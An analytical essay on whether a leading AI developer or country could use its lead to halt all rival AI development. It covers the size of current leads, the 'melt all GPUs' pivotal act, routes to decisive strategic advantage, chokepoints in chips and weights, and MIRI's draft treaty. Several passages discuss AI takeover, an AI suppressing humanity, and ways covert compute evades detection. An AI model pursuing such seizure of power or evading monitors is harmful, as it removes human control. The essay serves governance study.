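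Forethought's main reason for doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell services to them. If an American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, Germany would have the robots. The American government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely involve a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

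A single company would have to grow even faster. It might first get ahead through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves the algorithms that run on existing chips. If it then acquired $1 trillion worth of factories, machines and other physical capital, and had nine months before a rival caught up, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Forethought originally thought this unlikely, estimating that the first doublings after human-level AI would take about a year each. It later found the idea more plausible, because after a software intelligence explosion the company's AI would be well beyond human level.

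A country could far outgrow all the others without stopping them from building AI. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and one country had 99% of it, the other countries combined would still have an economy as large as the whole world's today. They could build a great deal of AI with that unless the leader prevented them.

### How large are the leads in 2026?

The leading companies are usually only months apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

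People who use the models also see little difference between the best ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google and then OpenAI with 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. If these scores work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

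Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The American lead looks smaller when measured by performance. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford's estimate that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead. Both findings can be right, because a small difference in performance may still take months to close.

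The lead over open-weight models is especially important for a halt, since anyone with enough computing power can run a published model. According to Epoch AI, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

That estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's four months is the time until an open model is no longer significantly worse than an earlier closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends a third method, comparing smooth trend lines, because the gap jumps with each new release. The average gap was 8 points and the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a rough version of this method gives about seven months.

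Open models are further behind in some skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in August. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. *How far behind are open models?* also found a larger gap on tests with unpublished questions, eight to ten months compared with four to six on public tests, possibly because developers of open models do more to improve their scores on the public ones.

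These leads would be decisive only if progress became extremely fast or the leader needed a fairly small advantage. With *p* = 1, a project three months ahead would be a thousand times as capable as its rival only if capability doubled every nine days. With a seven-month lead, capability would have to double every three weeks. Developers can't currently train new models anywhere near that fast.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

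A short lead could still grow if AI made AI research much faster and mainly helped the leader. Epoch AI's index offers some indirect evidence about the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning therefore more than doubled the rate of progress, but if AI had also been making research faster and faster, and nothing else had changed, the rate should have kept rising instead of staying about the same.

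AI could still be contributing a lot, because progress might have slowed without it as research became harder. And if each extra point on the index multiplies capability by the same amount, a straight line means that capability is growing exponentially, as in the model with *p* = 1, where a fixed lead always gives the same capability ratio.

If all the leading companies have similar AI researchers, they will all speed up, and the leader's advantage in time will shrink, as it does in Kokotajlo's corrected argument. The leader will gain more if it keeps its best AI researchers for itself.

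Public tests could easily miss such a lead. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the real gap between open and closed models may be larger than the measured one. A company that planned to stop its rivals would have even more reason to hide how far ahead it was. But its rivals may have unreleased models too, so if it can see only their public ones, it can't be sure how long its lead is, or even that it has one.

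## Why is the mechanism usually left vague?

A leader with a motive and a long enough lead still needs a way to stop everyone else. The usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, and uses them only to melt all GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which most companies train their AI. Yudkowsky made the example well known, but he calls it unrealistic and says he doesn't plan to do it.

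### What the chip-melting example is for

Yudkowsky explained the example of melting all GPUs in September 2021, in a written debate with AI governance researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment. He expected that after someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, only a few actors would have it for somewhere between three months and two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would increase its intelligence until it destroyed the world. He therefore thought someone had to use the first AGI to prevent this, and he used the example to show roughly how powerful that act would have to be.

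He thinks it would be a bad choice in practice. The nanosystems would have to work in the open air, among many things they mustn't damage, so making them safe would take a huge amount of alignment work. He had a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but it was outside the "Overton window", the range of policies people can propose without seeming extreme. The GPU example let him discuss acts on this scale and tell anyone who was outraged that he didn't plan to do it. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster published by his research institute, MIRI, he calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required.

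Yudkowsky also requires the halt to last. In an online exchange, he said melting the chips would count if the nanomachines also stopped anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas destroying the chips once would only cause a costly delay. Enforcing a ban is much more ambitious, because the machines have to stay in place worldwide and somebody has to decide when to lift it. Yudkowsky acknowledged machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, so whoever controlled them could threaten almost anyone.

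Some people think his standard is too high. In the discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* (a fab is a chip factory), a commenter would have accepted a ten-year delay if AI was otherwise going to kill everyone within two years. A nuclear power could attempt the attack in the title today without any AI, though the consequences would be horrifying. So whether an adequate act needs advanced AI at all depends partly on how long the halt has to last.

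### Could a weak AI do it?

Yudkowsky claims that any AI strong enough to stop all the others would also be strong enough to be dangerous. His argument, as MIRI gives it, is that if ordinary human ability were enough, people could stop AI development now. They can't, because they face opponents of about the same strength. The AI would therefore have to do something that people couldn't work out for themselves, and an AI that can do that is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it. He writes that using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter might be "cool", but Facebook's researchers could still destroy the world six months later.

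Yudkowsky hoped mathematics would be an exception. He told Ngo that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, that would immediately become the obvious line of research. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of one hard conjecture, a program with a vast memory for shallow mathematical patterns might find the proof without reasoning about the wider world. But nobody has found a way to use proofs to stop other AIs from being built.

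Ngo suggested that AI could instead speed up research on alignment. He thought systems trained mainly to understand the world might become much smarter than people without becoming equally inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, which he considered even more dangerous than designing nanosystems. He also doubted that developers could separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. In his example, a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and its builders can at best teach it to refuse to drive the blue ones.

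Yudkowsky overlooks work that people understand but can't do enough of. Checking the records of every large data centre, for example, might take more trained inspectors than exist. AI could do this without inventing anything beyond human understanding, although governments would still have to give it access to the records. His claim is therefore more convincing for a leader acting alone against resistance than for a halt that most governments want.

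### Predicting the winner without the moves

A common defence of vagueness is that one can predict that a much smarter opponent will win, but not how. Yudkowsky gives two examples in an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster at chess without being able to predict Kasparov's next move. And when a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he is confident that the car will get there, though he doesn't know which way it will turn at any junction.

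Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea more precise using Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect only Deep Blue to play well. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

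This confidence depends on a lot of background knowledge. The passenger knows that the friend wants to reach the airport, drives well and knows the city, and that a road goes there. Chess has fixed rules and a closed board, and Kasparov had a long record of victories. No AI has a record of stopping all its rivals, and nobody knows whether one could. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a human who knows the basic strategies.

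Chess with missing pieces shows how far skill can make up for a bad starting position. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. In a normal game, the amateur's chance of winning would have been about one in a million. The amateur won 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without two bishops, and 90% when it started without its queen.

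However, Stockfish assumes its opponent will play perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that only a weaker player would fall into. The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces against fallible humans. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* had beaten Stockfish on the first try when it played without a rook, but lost badly to Leela when it played without its queen. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that even Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, would lose a match of fast games to Leela if Leela started without a knight.

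An intelligent player can therefore overcome a much larger disadvantage than the Stockfish games suggested, but practice matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela plays much better without its queen than without both rooks, although the two losses are nearly equal by standard piece values. The gap may narrow once the developers train a version to play without both rooks. An AI could practise stopping every other AI project in the world only in simulations, which might leave out whatever mattered most.

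The real world also has no fixed set of legal moves, as chess does. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a chess player could do in real life, such as bribing the referee or switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking. *Rich domain* defines a rich domain as one where people can't search for all the best strategies and don't know enough about how it works to rule much out. Defenders of the chess argument think this freedom favours the smarter side. But being unable to rule out a winning move isn't a reason to expect one, and the weaker side has the same freedom. It could cut off the power or fire a missile at the data centre.

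Some events are also unpredictable however intelligent the predictor is. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes a ball bouncing between three disks. Even if the uncertainty about the ball's position starts no bigger than an atom, it grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces. An AI would therefore have to avoid plans that depend on predicting a long chain of events. It could still use plans that it corrected along the way, as a driver can reach the airport without predicting the traffic.

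The chess argument is most persuasive when the players are very unequal. A rival a few months behind would have a strong AI of its own, so the contest might be closer to Kasparov against another grandmaster than to Stockfish against an amateur.

### Plans that people won't publish

Some writers may know of a plausible method and choose not to describe it. Yudkowsky has not disclosed the act he prefers. In a second conversation with Ngo, he said that publishing his theory of how to build AGI would be "a disservice to Earth" if it was true, and that he couldn't soundly base an argument on it if it was false. Publishing a way to stop rivals raises much the same problem, since instructions for disabling the world's computers would also help criminals and hostile states.

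Writers may leave the mechanism vague to keep it secret, but then outsiders can't tell a good plan from a bad one, or from no plan at all. Secrecy is also easier to justify for some methods than for others. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates public capabilities, which still work after everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which don't. Nuclear weapons are public, and threatening to use them can be enough. A secret drone swarm belonging to an AI company is useful only while the government doesn't know about it. Describing a covert method might ruin it or help someone copy it, but describing a public one in general terms would do less harm.

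### How much do many routes help?

One reason to leave the mechanism vague is that a superintelligence might have so many ways to stop its rivals that at least one would probably work. Pimpale lists seven methods that might each be enough to dominate the world: a first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, autonomous weapons, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons and nanotechnology. The eighth entry is "unknown unknowns".

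If each of eight routes independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

Now suppose every route depends on the same condition, such as keeping the project secret long enough, which has a 20% chance of holding. If it holds, each route has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁸), or just under 20%.

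| Number of routes | Chance that one works if failures are independent | Chance that one works if all depend on one condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

Almost all of Pimpale's routes need the leader to stay ahead and keep control of its AI, so having more than one route doesn't help much if either condition fails. Several routes also need new weapons. Developing these takes experiments, energy and other slow or expensive inputs as well as intelligence, and the weapons may not work the first time anyone uses them in the field.

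A leader might not be able to try the routes one after another, either. MIRI notes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. A failed attempt would put everyone on guard against the next one, even if it used a different method.

Some failures would affect only one route. If molecular machines turned out to be impossible, cyberattacks would be no harder. Several routes are therefore better than one, but nobody can tell how much better without naming them and asking whether they could fail for the same reasons.

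### What depends on the missing step?

Critics say the whole argument depends on the unnamed method. One method might take an afternoon and another might need new factories, so without knowing which the leader would use, nobody can say how long a lead it needs, whether its rivals would notice in time, or how long the halt would last. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a related criticism, listing three questions the book doesn't settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman also reject the idea that an AI could take over by playing "3-dimensional chess".

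Critics with engineering experience add that thinking of a solution is usually a small part of the work. Even with a brilliant design, the AI would have to order parts, build machines to make other machines, and find out why the first version didn't work, and people might start asking questions about its factory in the meantime.

Yudkowsky has accused people with gentler plans of being vague themselves, writing that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague." *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening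 such plans are.

His questions are fair, because a system that can shut down any computer in the world needs a great deal of power, whatever it is called. But they also apply to the act he prefers to melting GPUs. He says that act would be easier to align, and nobody else can check his claim.

### Is molecular nanotechnology possible?

Ngo asked Yudkowsky what sort of nanotechnology he had in mind. Yudkowsky named *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, but expected the real technology to differ from it a lot. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them into larger structures. With the right instructions, such an "assembler" could build a wide range of products, including more assemblers.

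The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to guide many atoms at once, but its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, already assemble molecules without them. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said his assemblers would work without water and use mechanical devices to bring the molecules together. Neither persuaded the other, and Smalley died in 2005.

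A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would be able to do, and called for experiments. Since then, chemists have built a molecular machine that joins a few amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than a ribosome does. Biologists can also design proteins that don't exist in nature, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler that can copy itself.

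Smalley's argument about fingers doesn't refute Drexler's design, and bacteria prove that tiny machines can replicate. But Drexler's broader claims remain untested. Even with a working assembler, the chip-melting machines would have to spread through the open air, recognise GPUs, find the energy to melt them and leave everything else alone.

Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to build nanosystems. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but he has heard this objection less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem. However, he told Ngo that AlphaFold does only a small part of what nanotechnology would need, because it can't invent new concepts. He also said that real tests are expensive and that simulating enough of them would take an impossible amount of computation. He expected AI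 to master mathematics before nanotechnology.

### Would the first workable method be a surprise?

Pimpale argues that the first method to work would probably be one that people had already thought of. Familiar technologies are easier, so an AI should reach them first, and the first dangerous ones will probably be things that people would otherwise have expected within 20 to 50 years. An actor that wanted to dominate the world would also have a strong incentive to use the first method that worked, because its rivals might catch up if it waited for a better one.

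His example is the atomic bomb. In the 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described atomic weapons about thirty years before anyone built one. Wells knew that radium releases enormous energy as it slowly decays, and saw that releasing such energy much faster would make a terrible weapon, though he didn't know how anyone would do it.

If Pimpale is right, the chess argument is a weak reason to leave the mechanism vague. People can't predict every move of a superintelligence, but they can study the methods it would probably reach first, and perhaps prepare for them. The first workable method might also appear while the leading AI was only modestly ahead, long before its advantage was as large as Stockfish's over an amateur.

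But one successful prediction doesn't show how often such predictions succeed. Novelists have imagined many weapons that nobody ever built, and Wells is famous partly because he was right. Knowing that atomic weapons were possible also did little to help people defend against them. Pimpale's reasoning fits a slow takeoff best, since an AI that went from human level to superintelligence within days might move past the familiar methods before anyone had time to use them.

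## What would have to be controlled for AI to stop spreading?

A leader can stop others only by keeping them from getting something they need. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs behind progress in AI: algorithms, data and compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Compute depends on chips, chip factories and electricity, and using any of this takes skilled people. But anyone who obtains a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can do without most of the rest.

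### Chips

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual unit for measuring AI computing power. A chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, with 12 to 16 million already running. The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to double or triple in 2026. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so most of the estimates behind these totals could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

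Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American government could therefore control most of the world's AI compute by giving orders to five companies. Stopping only the leading AI developers would achieve less, because the top five developers probably used under half of the total.

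A halt also has to deal with any chips left over. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Those 10,000 chips are fewer than one in a thousand of the chips that were running at the end of 2025. Destroying 99% of the total would still leave enough for at least a dozen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, provided that people could bring the remaining chips together.

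American export controls show how hard it is to keep chips from a determined buyer. They have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. These figures exclude chips in other countries that Chinese customers can generally rent legally.

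### Chip factories

New chips are easier to control than existing ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

Copying this supply chain would be very slow. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), says that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

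China has begun to build a second supply chain. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, and it makes them without TSMC because export controls cut off its access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. The Chinese effort is still far behind. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But anyone who wanted to shut off the chip supply would have to control factories in China as well as in Taiwan.

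Closing the factories also wouldn't disable the chips people already have. Since 2017, developers have typically kept training some of the largest models on a leading chip for almost four years after its release, and smaller projects can use it for longer. Closing the factories would also be costly, because many of them make chips for phones, cars and games consoles.

### Electricity

Electricity is the least concentrated of the physical inputs. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that. So 10,000 chips need about 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes use. Almost any country could supply that much, and nobody could deny it to all of them without disabling power grids around the world.

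Electricity is more useful for finding data centres than for stopping them. The largest sites are hard to hide because they are so big and use so much power. But the best chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so a secret project doing a given amount of computation needs less power and becomes easier to hide.

### Algorithms, data and people

Researchers have already published the main algorithms behind today's AI, so anyone can learn and use them. Companies can keep their newest methods secret, but published methods can't be made secret again. Denying people better algorithms would mean banning research and publication. American law provides a precedent by treating information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts haven't settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against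 a magazine that planned to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

Much of the data is just as widespread, since developers have long trained models on text from the public internet. Carefully prepared data is scarcer, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. But AI models can write training material for other models, so anyone with a good model has a source of data.

Few people know how to build the best models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government could watch these people, interview them or pay them to do something else. After the Cold War, an international centre found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so they wouldn't sell their skills. But the pool of possible replacements is much larger. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and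 millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

### Finished weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers. If a company keeps the file on its own computers and lets customers use the model only over the internet, it can change the model, refuse a customer or switch the service off. Once it publishes the file, it loses these powers. Every copy works as well as the original and can run without an internet connection or the company's permission. Deleting the file from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and nobody has a list of who those people are.

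A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes more than a trillion. At one byte each, a trillion weights would fit on an ordinary disk. Running a model that size takes much more equipment, but 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have enough memory to hold it. To withdraw a published model, someone would have to find and search nearly every storage device in the world, including those not in use.

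Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty couldn't stop people from using models that are already public, so they propose limiting any further training to stop people from improving them. This would be enough only if the published models were fairly harmless. If one of them could do AI research, anyone could also get skilled labour by copying it, and inspectors would have to check what people used their AI for as well as what they trained.

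### Why one act isn't enough

If someone destroyed every AI chip in the world but left the factories intact, chip companies could replace them all within a year or two. In 2025, these companies sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s, or 10,000 every seven hours. The first large training run would need only a tiny fraction of the replacements.

Destroying the factories as well would cause a much longer delay. But the algorithms, data, published weights and most of the skilled people would survive, and researchers could keep looking for ways to train AI with fewer chips. Suppose a given capability takes *C*₀ FLOP to train today, and the requirement halves every *h* months. After *t* months, it will be

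*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP now and the requirement halves every eight months, it will take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in ten years, after 15 halvings. A consumer graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations per second could finish that in about a year. If a ban on open research lengthened the halving time to 24 months, there would be only five halvings in ten years, and the capability would still take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a year's work for a thousand such cards.

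The eight-month halving time is an older estimate by Epoch AI, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar ones, six months and seven and a half. Most later estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is slightly above that range.

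| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time | Time until one graphics card could do the work in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (research suppressed) | 24 months | 30 years |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 15 years |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 10 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 5.8 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 2.6 years |

### How far can anyone trust this calculation?

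The trend can't continue indefinitely. At tenfold a year, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 10¹⁶ in ten years, which one graphics card could do in less than two minutes. Progress would almost certainly slow down long before then, but nobody knows when. A single card might also have too little memory for the job.

The estimates are uncertain because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Those collected by Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Most rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model much more useful.

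Much of the improvement may also come from better data. One way to get it is distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Because distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, people could use it after a halt to make versions of published models with less compute, but it would help much less in reaching a level that no available model had reached.

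Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in a very small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If the trend continued to runs of 10²³ FLOP, the saving would be more than 20,000 times, but the experiments covered only much smaller runs. If this is right, people with a few graphics cards would gain less than the table suggests. A halt that kept everyone's training runs small might also slow further gains in efficiency.

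Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as two ordinary years of progress. An enforcer who relied on the average rate might be unprepared for such a jump.

The largest uncertainty is how much computation it would take to produce a superintelligence today. Developers have already used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without producing one, so 10²⁶ isn't enough with the methods they used. Every tenfold increase in the true requirement would add about 27 months to the wait if the halving time is eight months, or one year at Epoch AI's best guess. If superintelligence takes 10³⁰ FLOP today, for example, it would be about 19 years at the slower rate, or eight and a half at the faster one, before one graphics card could do the work in a year.

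Better chips would shorten all of these times. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, though a halt that closed the chip factories would stop most of that improvement.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how falling costs spread AI capabilities. If a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, the performance *p* of its model is

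*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ gives the number of operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve the first function and better algorithms improve the second. Chips and algorithms have both been improving quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This has an access effect, which is that more people can afford any given level of performance, and a performance effect, which is that any given budget buys a better model. Big spenders therefore discover new capabilities first and stay ahead, while everyone else reaches the same capabilities later. Pilz and colleagues add that big spenders can lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling, since nobody can do much better than 99% on a test.

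The access effect makes a halt harder to enforce, because the number of people the actor has to stop keeps growing. The performance effect helps the actor as long as it keeps developing its own AI. By the time a small group could build what the leader has today, the leader might have something far better and be able to contain the group's AI. This defence fails if AI at today's level can already do irreparable harm. Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a superior AI can't protect people from a weaker one.

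One proposal is that governments use the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to prepare defences. If defence looks hopeless, they would need ways to stop the capability from spreading. A developer can remove that interval by publishing the model's weights.

### A halt in the form of a treaty

The MIRI draft is the most concrete description of what a halt would require. Unlike the end-of-history scenario, it would bind its leading members, the United States and China, as well as everyone else, and the halt would end once people knew how to build superintelligence safely. But a leader that wanted to exempt itself would have to control the same things.

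The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers already use more than that. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, and it could use only methods from an approved list.

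To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site if it wasn't already at one. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

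The figure of 16 is a compromise, because a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be very difficult.

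Inspectors would also monitor the registered chips constantly, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they would have them switched off. Chips with built-in monitoring could eventually make this less intrusive, but secure versions might take two to five years to develop. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the treaty could buy almost none.

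These rules would become too weak if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the ban's threshold would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within about four years to keep that capability out of reach. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would have to drop that far in two years. The draft would therefore also ban research into much more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

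The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify. Spies and whistleblowers could probably expose a project with thousands of chips and a large staff. But a few people with ordinary computers could look for a completely different way of building AI, perhaps one that needs far less compute. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than today's AI does, which suggests that more efficient methods exist.

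A government that suspected cheating could request a surprise inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this.

Members could begin with sanctions against a country that persisted, then go on to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. These "Protective Actions" could also target countries that had never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its AI chips and the equipment for making them. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

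Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, but their draft is still useful for judging other proposals. A leader acting alone would need substitutes for all of these inspectors, registers and laws, and would have to manage without help from the governments it was stopping.

### Does a halt mean suppressing people forever?

Some critics think that the usual talk of melting chips leaves out the most important part, which is stopping people from building new ones. People who lost their chips would want to replace them, especially if nobody had told them why the chips had to go. They would see the ban as an intolerable limit on their freedom and would try to overthrow whoever imposed it. To keep the ban in place, the AI would therefore have to suppress humanity indefinitely. An AI that could do that would have many ways to prevent rivals besides melting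 chips, so these critics consider the technical details secondary.

The same critics suggest that a well-meaning AI should show people how powerful it is, explain the danger and then switch itself off. People could then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. This would avoid permanent suppression, but it might not halt AI development, since people could hear the explanation and keep building AI anyway.

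Defenders of a halt can reply that it needn't affect most people very much. Hardly anyone owns 16 H100s, and individuals don't build machines like ASML's. An actor that controlled TSMC, ASML, the memory makers and Huawei's suppliers could keep AI chips scarce without disrupting most people's lives. Governments already limit access to the materials for nuclear weapons without supervising everyone who studies physics. Governments, AI companies and researchers would have the most reason to resist.

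This reply is convincing while advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips. It weakens as that number falls, because the enforcer then has to watch smaller data centres and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Slowing the fall in the number of chips needed means controlling research, which affects far more people than controlling a few factories does.

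The force needed to stop AI from spreading depends partly on what people believe. If most people thought that the next AI might kill everyone, many would obey a ban willingly and report neighbours who broke it. A secret halt would have no such support. Even a popular halt would have to be enforced against the few who disagreed, and they could act alone more easily as training became cheaper.

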